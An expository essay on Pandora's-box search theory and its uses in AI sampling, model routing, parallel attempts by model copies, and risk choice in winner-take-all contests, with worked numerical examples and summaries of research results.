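Pandora must also open a box before she can take what is inside. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement. Suppose a student can visit two schools at a cost of 0.25 each, or enrol without visiting. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal chance. Their reservation prices are 4 and 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule a student who must visit before enrolling visits A first, and gets 2.56 on average after visit costs. A student who can enrol unseen should visit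 B first. If B is worth 0, the student enrols at A without a visit, and if B is worth 3, the student visits A to see whether it is better. This plan gives 2.63 on average. A's good average makes it attractive but also makes it a useful fallback, and a student who visits A first can no longer save the 0.25 by enrolling there unseen.

Pandora also gets nothing from the boxes she rejects, unlike Groves with his linked uranium plants. In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber looked for a version of the rule for payoffs that depend on all the rewards found. They proved that such a rule can be optimal for every set of costs and odds only if the problem can be restated as Weitzman's.

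Weitzman left out projects that a sponsor can abandon partway through, which is how the Air Force would have used its prototypes. Kleinberg and colleagues later showed that a version of his rule still works for these projects. The sponsor recalculates a project's reservation price at each stage and always continues with the project with the highest price.

### Stopping rules for AI sampling

Kalayci and colleagues treat each response from a language model as a box. Every response to a given prompt comes from the same model at the same price, so the boxes are identical and their order doesn't matter. The rule reduces to stopping at the first response that scores above a single threshold.

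Nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, so the algorithm estimates the threshold from the responses so far and attaches a margin of error. It stops only when the best score exceeds the upper end of that margin, so it keeps sampling while the estimate is uncertain. For example, if rewards are exponentially distributed with mean μ, the threshold is μ ln(μ/c), and the algorithm computes the upper end from an upper bound on μ.

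A reward model is trained to rate responses, but the same score may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. For each prompt, the algorithm therefore fits a curve to the better half of the scores so far and uses it to estimate the score that only the best 1% of responses would reach. It then compares every response with that benchmark, using a formula for the chance that a user would prefer one response to another.

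Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. The adaptive method matched the quality of a fixed best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer responses, and it saved the most when the quality target was strict. When both methods generated the same number of responses on average, the adaptive one found the better response in more than 54% of comparisons at most of the averages tested (50% would be a tie). The gain is useful but modest, and it was measured with the same reward model that was used to guide the search.

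*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger savings with a Bayesian method. The method assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, makes a first estimate from three responses, and updates it after each new one. It stops soon if the scores are close together, because another response is unlikely to score much higher. The paper compares the method with a fixed best-of-32 on mathematics problems, measuring whether the chosen answers were correct.

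| Model | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, adaptive | Average responses, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The adaptive method used 51% to 84% fewer responses than a fixed 32 and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Part of the saving comes from the choice of 32, since a smaller fixed number might have done nearly as well. Wan and colleagues note that drawing responses one after another takes longer than drawing them all at once.

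When checking an answer costs more than generating it, the system also has to decide which answers to check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a system with a cheap score for every candidate and an expensive test that settles whether it is correct. If the system knows the odds, it should test a candidate whenever its chance of passing exceeds a threshold τ, which solves an equation much like Weitzman's:

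test cost × E[max(chance of passing − τ, 0)] = τ × generation cost.

Suppose a candidate costs 1 to generate and 10 to test, and that half the candidates have a 40% chance of passing while the rest have a 2% chance. The threshold for testing a candidate is then a one-third chance of passing. Testing only the promising half costs an average of 30 per correct answer, compared with about 52 for testing every candidate.

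Their practical algorithm is not given the odds. It gradually generates more candidates and tests those with the highest scores. On problems where the model had produced at least one correct answer, the algorithm always found one. The most efficient fixed plan that did as well took 2.9 times as much effort on the HMMT mathematics contest and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The savings are large because the problems differ so much in difficulty that a fixed plan able to solve the hardest wastes most of its effort on the easy ones.

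All of these rules assume that the responses arrive in the order the model produced them. A provider who charges for each response has a reason to change that order. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can rearrange the responses so that a stopping rule seems to need more of them.

### Choosing between different models

A stopping rule for identical boxes cannot help a sponsor choose an approach. Suppose a model always takes the safe approach in the running example. Every response scores 60, so an adaptive rule would stop the search as soon as there were enough responses to show that the scores don't vary. The sponsor would never learn that a search through long shots could earn up to 80. Kalayci and colleagues expect their method to extend to several models, but they leave that case to future work.

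In *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026) study a company that doesn't know the odds in advance. It receives a stream of requests and can send each one to several models that differ in price and quality. For each kind of request, their algorithm learns a reservation price for every model, tries the models in descending order of reservation price, and stops when an answer is good enough. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall against a company that knew all the odds grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average shortfall per request shrinks towards zero. The result is theoretical, and the algorithm needs many similar requests to learn from.

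In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), opening a box instead means getting a better estimate, at a cost, of how well a model would answer, for instance by reading the first 20 tokens of its reasoning. Like Doval's student, the system can also choose a box without opening it. Because a hard question tends to lower every model's score, the system updates its estimates for the other models each time it opens a box. The table gives the average loss from choosing the wrong model plus the cost of the estimates, so lower figures are better.

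| Task | Cheap estimates only | Always pay for better estimates | Reservation prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, two models | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Factual questions, three models | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Mixed benchmarks, over 100 models | 0.393 | 2.356 | 0.386 |

A simpler method did equally well on mathematics and almost as well on the mixed benchmarks. It used more compute on estimates only when the low-compute estimates were close, but its budget was taken from the reservation-price method.

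A language model can also apply the rule itself if it knows the odds. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved small problems with three boxes. When the prompt stated the odds and the model could reason before acting, it followed the best plan in 94% of cases. It did much worse without the odds. The order in which to try options depends heavily on a long shot's odds, which are hard to learn. The long shot's reservation price is 80 if it succeeds 10% of the time, 60 at 5% and 33 at 3%. Even at 10%, a sponsor who tested it 20 times would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no successes.

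## Choosing a batch of attempts that all start together

A sponsor in a hurry has to start all its attempts at once, so it must choose their number and mix in advance and pay for every one. A programmer who sends one prompt to several coding agents is in the same position. Running attempts in sequence is slower, but the sponsor then pays for another only if the earlier ones were not good enough.

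### The funding rule

Let m be the best result among the other attempts in the batch. An attempt with result x makes an expected marginal contribution of

E[max(x − m, 0)].

The sponsor should keep adding attempts as long as the next one's expected contribution exceeds its cost. This rule uses the formula that defines the reservation price, but replaces the sure reward z with m, which is still unknown when the batch starts.

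In the running example, the safe approach pays 60 for certain, the long shot pays 100 with probability 0.1, and each attempt costs 2. The best single attempt is a safe one. A second safe attempt adds nothing, because the better of two sure 60s is still 60. A long shot adds 40 if it succeeds, or 4 on average. The next one adds 40 only if it succeeds and the first fails, so it is worth 3.6. The kth long shot adds

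4 × 0.9^(k−1).

The seventh adds about 2.13 and the eighth about 1.91, so the best batch has one safe attempt and seven long shots.

| Batch | Expected best result | After cost |
|---|---|---|
| One safe | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Eight safe | 60.0 | 44.0 |
| Eight long shots | 57.0 | 41.0 |
| One safe, seven long shots | 80.9 | 64.9 |
| One safe, eight long shots | 82.8 | 64.8 |

The same eight attempts in sequence would earn 69.5, so starting them together costs the sponsor 4.6.

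The batch should include long shots only if the first one adds more than it costs. With a prize R and a success probability p, the first long shot adds p(R − 60) to the expected value of the safe attempt. At a cost of 2, a prize of 100 requires a success probability above 5%, and a success probability of 10% requires a prize above 80. If the first long shot fails this test, so will every additional one like it.

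### Building the batch one attempt at a time

A greedy method builds the batch by adding whichever attempt contributes most at each step, and it never reconsiders an earlier choice. Greedy methods often miss the best combination, but Chade and Smith (2006) proved in *Simultaneous Search* that this one finds it when the options are independent and each either succeeds, with a known payoff, or fails. Their main example is a student who must apply to several colleges at the same time and can attend only one. With twenty colleges, there are more than a million possible sets of applications, but the greedy method needs at most 210 evaluations.

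One of their examples, with values scaled up by 100, has three colleges. College A is worth 100 and admits the student with probability 0.1. College B is worth 50 and admits with probability 0.9, while C is worth 48 and always admits. B and C are the best single choices, worth 45 and 48 on average, but applying to both is worth only 49.8. Applying to A and C is worth 53.2, because A is much better than C if it admits the student, while B is only slightly better.

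Chade and Smith show that the best batch is generally riskier than a collection of the best single options, but less risky than the options Weitzman's rule would try first. The running example fits this pattern, since the batch rule chooses the safe approach first and then adds long shots, whereas a sponsor searching in sequence starts with the long shots. Chade and Smith also conclude that a student should never apply to a college just because it is likely to admit them. Similarly, certainty alone would not justify including the safe approach, which belongs in the batch because it has by far the best average payoff.

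The greedy method can miss the best batch when options have more than two possible results. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) gives an example with three options and room for two. The first is worth 1.8, 1.2 or 0 with equal probability, the second is worth 1.5 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, and the third is always worth slightly more than 1. The greedy method picks the third option first and ends up with a pair worth about 1.33 on average, while the first two together are worth 1.4. For a batch of fixed size, however, the greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, even if the options are correlated.

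### Why separate scores are not enough

A sponsor with many possible approaches may want to score each one separately and fund those with the highest scores. Kleinberg and Raghu asked how well this works for a team that is only as good as its best member.

Choosing candidates by their average score can work very badly when only the best result counts. Suppose some candidates always score slightly more than 1, while others score 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. The steady candidates have the higher average, but the best score among ten of them is still about 1, compared with an expected best score of almost 10 among ten erratic ones. In the worst case, a team of k candidates chosen by average has an expected best score only 1/k as high as that of the best team.

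Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by its potential, which is the expected best of k independent tries by that candidate. They prove that the resulting team is within a fixed factor of the best one, whatever the team's size, although the factor in their proof is close to 30. In the running example, the potential over eight tries is 60 for the safe approach and 57.0 for the long shot, so the sponsor would fund eight safe attempts. Over nine tries the long shot's potential rises to 61.3, so the sponsor would fund nine long shots. The score measures the long shot's upside correctly, but choosing by it never produces the mixed batch, which is worth about 20 points more than either uniform batch.

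Choosing a batch is difficult because an option's value depends on the others in it. In Kleinberg and Raghu's example, one option pays 1 for certain and another pays 4/3 half the time. If the other member of the batch pays 2 half the time, the sure option is the better partner, with an expected best payoff of 1.5 compared with 1.33. If the other member also pays 1 for certain, the risky option is better, at 1.17 compared with 1. A score given to each option separately can't rank the two correctly in both cases. The example proves that no such score can guarantee a result closer to the best than a factor of 9/8.

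### How many attempts to buy

If every attempt draws its result from the same distribution, the number of attempts worth making depends mainly on the upper tail, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they get better. Product developers who test several designs at once face the same calculation. The table compares three distributions that all have an average of 25, when each attempt costs 2.

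| Distribution of results | Best number of attempts | Expected best result | After cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 50 | 4 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| Exponential | 12 | 77.6 | 53.6 |
| Pareto, tail exponent 2 | 30 | 121.9 | 61.9 |

In the first case the maximum is 50, and the best result is already close to it after a few attempts. An exponential distribution has no maximum, and the nth attempt raises the expected best result by 25/n. In the Pareto case, a score twice as high is only four times as hard to exceed, so the expected best result grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. A sponsor who knows only the average can't tell whether to buy four attempts or 30. The upper tail is also the hardest part of a distribution to estimate, because few attempts land there.

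### Attempts that fail together

The calculation for the running example assumed the long shots are independent. Suppose instead that they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same untested idea. The first long shot still adds 4 to the safe attempt before costs, but the others add nothing. The best batch is then one attempt of each kind, which earns 60 after costs. A sponsor who wrongly assumed independence and bought seven long shots would earn 48, which is 10 less than a single safe attempt would earn.

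Partial correlation gives results in between. Suppose again that the long shot works one time in five on half of all tasks and never on the other half. The kth long shot then adds 4 × 0.8^(k−1), so the sponsor should buy four, and the batch earns 61.8.

Correlation can also change which options belong in the batch. Suppose a student has an even chance at each of two colleges, worth 100 and 90, and an 80% chance at a third worth 50. If the decisions are independent, the best pair of applications is to the first two colleges, with an expected value of 72.5. If the first two always make the same decision, the second application adds nothing, and the best pair is the first and third colleges, with an expected value of 70 as long as the third decides independently. In a working paper, Chade and Smith advise taking risks rather than applying to a safety school, unless success rates are positively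 correlated.

Real applicants do apply to safety schools, and Ali and Shorrer (2025), in *Hedging When Applying*, attribute this to correlation between schools' decisions. In their model, rejection by one school makes rejection by more selective schools more likely, so the best set of applications includes both safe and ambitious schools. A safe option is most valuable when an applicant is weaker than expected, because every selective school may then reject them.

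### Copies that cannot divide the work

The best batch of eight needs one safe attempt and seven long shots. Eight copies of a model that receive the same prompt and cannot communicate have no way to arrange this. They share a policy, so each takes the long shot with the same probability q. If they randomise independently, the expected best result is

100 − 40(1 − 0.1q)⁸ − 60(0.9q)⁸.

A copy fails to produce a 100 with probability 1 − 0.1q. If none of the eight produces a 100, the batch loses at least 40 compared with a success. The last term covers the case where all eight take the long shot and fail, so the sponsor doesn't get even the safe 60.

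| Probability of taking the long shot | Expected best result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 73.4 |
| 0.71 | 76.1 |
| 0.875 | 71.9 |
| 1 | 57.0 |

The best probability of each copy taking a long shot is about 0.71, which yields 4.7 less than the best assigned batch. About 3.0 of that loss arises because the copies take 5.7 long shots on average instead of seven. The other 1.7 comes from the 2.8% chance that all eight take long shots and fail. Setting the probability to 7/8, to match the ideal proportion, does worse than setting it to 1/2, because about a third of the time no copy would take the safe approach.

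The loss is large compared with the gain expected from the batch. If the sponsor can also choose the number of copies, its best plan is to run ten that each take the long shot with probability 0.77. This earns 60.5 after costs, which is 2.5 more than a single safe attempt, while the assigned batch earns 6.9 more than the safe attempt.

### Why no single copy can improve on the shared policy

A copy might try to do better by predicting whether the other seven will take the safe approach or the long shot, then doing the opposite. But the other copies reason in the same way, so all eight could end up making the same choice.

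At the best shared probability, a copy gains nothing from such reasoning, because its expected marginal contribution is about 2.65 whether it takes the safe approach or the long shot. The shared policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no copy can improve its payoff by changing only its own behaviour.

This holds in any game where everyone receives the same payoff. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used it to study voters who want the same outcome but have different information. If a set of strategies earns the highest possible common payoff, no voter can gain by switching, because any gain would raise everyone's payoff above that maximum. The best shared strategy is also an equilibrium, but proving this takes another step because a copy that switches no longer shares the strategy.

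Emmons and colleagues supply that step and extend the result to policies that are only locally best, meaning that no small change to the shared probabilities improves them. Suppose one copy could raise the payoff by switching to the long shot. If every copy switches with a small probability ε, the chance that exactly one switches is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from several at once. This small shared change therefore improves the policy, so the policy was not locally best.

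An equilibrium can still be worse than a plan in which several copies change together. If one copy in the running example always takes the safe approach while the others keep randomising, the expected best result stays at 76.1. But the other seven can now take the long shot without risking the safe result, and if they all do, the expected best result rises to 80.9. Emmons and colleagues point out that retraining one copy at a time cannot find the first improvement from such an equilibrium, because at least two copies have to change. In their tests on games with random payoffs, the best shared policy randomised in 36% to 60% of games, and in those games copies could do better by adopting different policies.

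Numbering the copies solves the problem. If each prompt includes a different number from one to eight, all the copies can share one policy, which is to take the safe approach as number one and the long shot otherwise. The sponsor could also ask for the safe approach in one prompt and the long shot in the other seven. Either method recovers the full 80.9 if the copies follow the instructions and the sponsor has correctly identified the two approaches. Having each copy privately draw a random number would not help, because no copy would know what the others drew.

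### How often AI attempts fail together

Repeated attempts by one model often fail on the same tasks. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports results for eight attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The table gives the figures for a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. For comparison, the last column shows what the figures would be if every attempt at every task succeeded independently with probability 35.9%.

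| Attempts | Tasks solved at least once | If all attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 43.4% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 83.1% |
| 8 | 53.8% | 97.1% |

All eight attempts succeeded on 18.7% of the tasks, and all eight failed on 46.2%. After one failure, a second attempt at the same task had only about a 12% chance of success. The main reason is probably that some tasks are much harder for the model than others.

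We can apply the funding rule to these figures. A second attempt raises the chance of a correct repair by 7.5 percentage points, so if each attempt costs 2, the second is worth buying when the repair is worth more than about 27. The fifth to eighth attempts add an average of 1.25 points each, so the repair would have to be worth about 160 to justify buying all four.

In other coding benchmarks, repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks, though to different degrees. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), many models fail roughly half of its tasks in all three trials. The share of tasks solved at least once is two to three times the share solved every time, so results still vary between attempts on many tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. The second attempt added almost as many solved tasks as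 would be expected if the attempts were independent, but the third added only one. With so few tasks, this may be partly luck.

The attempts also fail in similar ways. *SWE-Trail* (2026) examined which files a coding agent changed in five attempts at each software issue. Later attempts changed fewer and fewer files that earlier attempts had not. Successful attempts would be expected to edit the same files, since the bug is usually in one place, but the attempts also overlapped heavily on issues where all five failed, so the agent repeatedly edited places where its repairs did not work.

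### Whether different models help

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them may not make attempts much less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models, which a sponsor would most like to combine, tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

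Shared wrong answers do more damage to a majority vote than to best-of-n. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A sponsor who could recognise the correct answer would therefore gain a good deal from using all 15 models instead of only the best one, although some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

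Software engineers studied shared failures long before AI models wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

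Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools and 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the program. An initial screen of 200 test cases left 48 programs, which they then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 115.

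Changing the tool only modestly reduced shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had at least one failure. Both failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs made with the same tool, and in 87 of 158 pairs made with different tools. Changing the programming language did not remove the shared failures either. Many programs had the same geometric error. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle passing through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

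Even so, combining programs helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of a million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Best-of-n could do better, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and about 92% of groups of three include at least one of them. But all 48 had passed the 200 screening tests, so those tests could not have identified the programs that never failed.

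The experiment covers only one specification. Each combination of tool, model and language produced one program, so the experiment cannot measure how much repeated attempts by the same combination differ. Ron and colleagues also cite a study by Kodati and colleagues in which taking candidate programs from several models solved more problems than taking them all from one. Using several models can therefore help even when their failures are far from independent.

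### What assigned approaches could add

Ron and colleagues gave every agent the same specification and did not suggest an algorithm. Their experiment tests whether different tools lead to different approaches, but it does not show what would happen if the sponsor assigned the approaches. Telling agents to use a different geometric method might have avoided the shared error with the circles. This would be less useful if the model could not solve the task at all, or if nobody knew which part of the specification was causing trouble.

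Suppose a bug has ten equally likely causes, and a copy succeeds if it investigates the right one. If seven copies choose causes independently at random, at least one finds the right cause 52% of the time. If the sponsor assigns each copy a different cause, the chance rises to 70%. When the batch also includes a safe attempt, assigning different causes raises the expected best result from 80.9 to 88.

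Assignment can also push copies away from the approaches they would carry out best. Suppose seven copies would each have a 10% chance of success if left to choose their own approach. If those attempts would have been independent, seven assigned attempts whose successes never overlap need an average chance of about 7.5% to give the same chance of at least one success. If the copies would all have made the same choice and succeeded or failed together, an average of about 1.4% is enough. The more alike the attempts would have been, the more individual quality the sponsor can give up for variety.

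## How a prize for first place changes the choice of risk

A sponsor that runs its own batch can assign one safe attempt and seven long shots. In a winner-take-all contest, each entrant instead picks the approach most likely to win.

### The chance of finishing first

Let F(x) be the probability that one rival's result is below x. An entrant with a result of x beats that rival with probability F(x). If it faces n − 1 independent rivals and ties are impossible, it beats all of them with probability

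F(x)^(n−1).

When the prize is fixed, an entrant wants the highest chance of winning, whatever its average result. Suppose there are eight entrants, and each rival's result is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. An entrant certain to score 50 beats any one rival half the time, but beats all seven only 0.8% of the time (1 in 128). A score of 95 beats all seven 70% of the time, so an entrant with a 10% chance of scoring 95 and a 90% chance of scoring 0 wins 7.0% of the time, although its average score is only 9.5.

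Against a single rival the order reverses: the sure 50 wins half the time and the gamble wins 9.5% of the time. With one rival of this kind, the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the result, so only the average result matters. With seven rivals, the chance is almost flat over most of the range of results and rises very steeply near the top. A mediocre result is worth little more than a terrible one, so an entrant loses little by risking it for a chance at a top result.

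### Leaving a field of safe rivals

In the running example, the safe approach yields 60 for certain and the long shot yields 100 with probability 0.1. Suppose eight entrants compete for a fixed prize and a random draw settles ties. If seven play safe, the eighth wins 1/8 of the time by also playing safe and 1/10 of the time by taking the long shot. Playing safe is better whatever mix of approaches the seven rivals choose. All eight therefore play safe, although a sponsor choosing for them would fund seven long shots and one safe approach.

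If everyone else in a field of n plays safe, an entrant should gamble when its chance of success exceeds 1/n. A long shot with a 10% chance therefore becomes attractive once there are 11 entrants. The size of its payoff doesn't matter as long as it exceeds 60. In a field of eight, an entrant should reject a 10% chance of 1,000 but accept a 20% chance of 61. The sponsor's test for adding a long shot, p(R − 60) > c, would rank those two gambles in the opposite order.

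With 11 to 34 entrants, neither approach can take over the whole field. Each rival that gambles and fails leaves fewer entrants to share the tie at 60, which makes safety more attractive to the rest. If every entrant takes the long shot with probability q, a safe entrant wins with probability

[(1 − 0.1q)ⁿ − (0.9q)ⁿ] / [n(1 − q)].

In a symmetric equilibrium where entrants mix the two approaches, this must equal 1/n, the average chance of winning.

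| Entrants | Probability that each takes the long shot |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 |
| 11 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.97 |
| 35 or more | 1 |

When all the others gamble, a lone safe entrant wins only if every one of them fails. With 35 entrants, that happens with probability 0.9³⁴, or 2.78%, less than the 2.86% chance it would have by gambling too. With 34 entrants, the safe entrant would win 3.09% of the time, compared with 2.94% if it gambled. So 35 is the smallest field in which everyone taking the long shot is an equilibrium.

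### Gambles of any size

Most contestants can choose whether to gamble and how far. In a casino tournament, players pay a fixed entry fee, receive equal stacks of chips, and gamble until time runs out. The player with the most chips wins the prize. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models this kind of competition. Each entrant starts with the same amount, which we can set at 1, and privately watches their holding move up and down at random. They may stop at any time and must stop if the holding reaches zero. The entrant with the highest final holding wins.

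Suppose first that the gambles are fair, so they neither gain nor lose on average. An entrant who chooses when to stop can then produce any distribution of final results that averages 1 and never falls below zero. Each entrant in the contest is therefore choosing one of these distributions.

If everyone keeps the starting 1, each wins 1/n of the time. But one entrant could gamble until it either reaches 1.01 or goes broke. It would reach 1.01 with probability 1/1.01, or about 99%, and so win almost every time. The same incentive rules out bunching at any other positive value. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2018) gives a general form of this gamble. For example, an entrant could gain 0.01 with probability 10/11 and lose 0.1 with probability 1/11. This leaves the entrant's average value unchanged but beats everyone at the old value ten times out of eleven.

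In a symmetric equilibrium, then, results spread over a continuous range from zero upwards. An entrant must be equally willing to stop anywhere in that range, since otherwise it would avoid some of the values. A fair gamble between two values in the range must therefore leave its chance of winning unchanged, which means that F(x)^(n−1) rises in a straight line. The line starts at 0, because a result of zero never wins. It passes through 1/n at x = 1, because keeping the starting amount must do as well as any other equilibrium choice. Hence

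F(x)^(n−1) = x/n, so F(x) = (x/n)^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and n.

No entrant can improve on this, because any distribution that averages 1 wins with probability at most 1/n. Results above n use up part of that average without raising the chance of winning, since a result of n already beats everyone.

With two entrants, each result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. An entrant can produce this distribution by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and stopping once its holding has risen or fallen by that amount. In larger fields, most entrants lose nearly everything. With eight, the median result is 1/16 of the starting amount, and only about a quarter of entrants finish with more than they started with.

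The best of n results exceeds x with probability 1 − F(x)ⁿ, which gives an expected best of

n²/(2n − 1).

A sponsor who controlled the attempts could have each one take a gamble that scores n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. At least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so the expected best score would be n[1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ].

| Entrants | Share finishing below the starting 1 | Expected best, contest | Expected best, every attempt gambles between 0 and n |
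|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.29 | 2.73 |
| 8 | 74% | 4.27 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 85% | 10.26 | 12.83 |

With eight entrants, the contest's best result averages 4.27. That is well above the 1 the sponsor would get if nobody gambled, but below the available 5.25. If longer odds were possible, the sponsor could do better still, because the best of eight gambles that each yield either 0 or 100 averages 7.73.

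Contestants will not follow the sponsor's plan because an entrant can improve its chance of winning by playing safe. If seven rivals each gamble on ending with either 0 or 8, all seven end with 0 39% of the time. An entrant that keeps its 1 wins whenever that happens, which is about three times its equal share of one in eight. In equilibrium, many results must therefore be modest, so that keeping the 1 no longer gives an entrant this advantage.

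Feng and Hobson add a supervisor who penalizes losers for stopping too soon, meaning that they would have won by continuing and stopping at the best later moment. This has exactly the same effect as adding rivals. If the penalty is as large as the prize, eight entrants gamble as if there were 15. A penalty for having passed up a winning result earlier makes entrants stop sooner.

### When the gambles lose on average

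Contestants may gamble even when the odds are against them. Suppose a contestant has only a 12% chance of doubling its starting amount before going broke, compared with 50% under fair odds. It still has a 98% chance of gaining 1% before going broke. If all its rivals stand still, that small gain is enough to win, so everyone standing still cannot be an equilibrium.

The straight line in the fair case now becomes a curve:

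F(x)^(n−1) = (1/n) × (e^(ax) − 1)/(e^a − 1).

Here a measures how bad the odds are, and the chance of doubling before going broke is 1/(1 + e^a). The curve gets steeper as x rises, which offsets an entrant's average loss from continuing. The results below come from Seel and Strack's formula.

| Chance of doubling first | Highest result, eight entrants | Average result, eight entrants | Average result, two entrants |
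|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair) | 8.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 27% | 2.69 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 12% | 1.98 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 0.7% | 1.41 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 0.005% | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

As the odds worsen, entrants aim lower and stop sooner, but they lose more on average for each moment they gamble. The average total loss is greatest at intermediate odds, which are unfavorable but still keep entrants playing. With eight entrants it peaks at about 48% of the starting amount, while with two it never exceeds 9%.

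The result depends on contestants being able to watch their own progress and stop when ahead. Seel and Strack note that if two contestants had to fix their stopping dates in advance, neither would gamble at unfavourable odds. A contestant who cannot stop after a small gain has no way to edge past a rival with only a small expected loss.

### How many entrants win

In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler study contests in which a fixed share of the entrants win. They conclude that an entrant should prefer a riskier performance when fewer than half win and a less risky one when more than half win.

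In a large field where every rival's result follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, an entrant needs about 62.8 to win if the top 10% win. An ordinary entrant has a 10% chance of reaching that score. Doubling its standard deviation to 20 raises the chance to 26%, or to 19% if its mean also falls to 45. If the top 90% win instead, the cut-off is 37.2, and doubling the standard deviation lowers the chance of winning from 90% to 74%. More variation helps when an average result would lose and hurts when an average result would win.

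Correlation works in a similar way, because winning depends on the gap between an entrant's result and the cut-off. Suppose half of the variance in everyone's results comes from a shared cause, such as how well a popular method suits the task. An entrant that uses that method tends to do well or badly along with the field. If it switches to an unrelated method with the same mean and standard deviation, its chance of finishing in the top 10% rises from 10% to 23%. If the top 90% win, the switch lowers its chance of winning from 90% to 77%. A contest with few winners therefore rewards entrants for being different, but it is hard for copies of one model to differ from each other.

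Dividing the prize also changes how far entrants gamble. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) extends Seel and Strack's model to any division in which a higher rank never earns less. With fair gambles, an entrant's expected share of the prize money is still x/n in equilibrium, and the highest result worth aiming for is where x/n equals the first prize. For eight entrants starting at 1, the division has a large effect.

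| Division of the prize | Highest result | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| All to first place | 8.00 | 4.27 |
| Half each to first and second | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Equal shares to all but last place | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The average result is 1 in every row, so the whole difference comes from the spread of results. Nutz and Zhang prove that giving the whole prize to first place maximizes the expected best result, whether the gambles gain or lose on average. But when the gambles lose on average, more equal prizes raise the average result because entrants stop sooner.

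### Entrants who are behind

The threshold of 1/n applies when entrants have equal prospects, but not to an entrant who is behind. If a rival is certain to score 61 and the entrant's safe approach would score 60, playing safe never wins, so any gamble with some chance of beating 61 is better.

The outcome changes if one of the eight entrants in the earlier contest has a safe approach worth 61 instead of 60, and everyone knows it. The leader does best by playing safe, but the other seven no longer have a reason to, so they all take the long shot. The leader wins 48% of the time, and each of the others wins 7.5% of the time. The one-point lead has changed eight safe attempts into one safe attempt and seven long shots, which is the mix the sponsor would have chosen.

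In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise that a contestant should generally maximise variability when in a weak position, whether from a low mean, a large handicap or a poor earlier round, and minimise it when in a strong one. In some contests an intermediate level is best.

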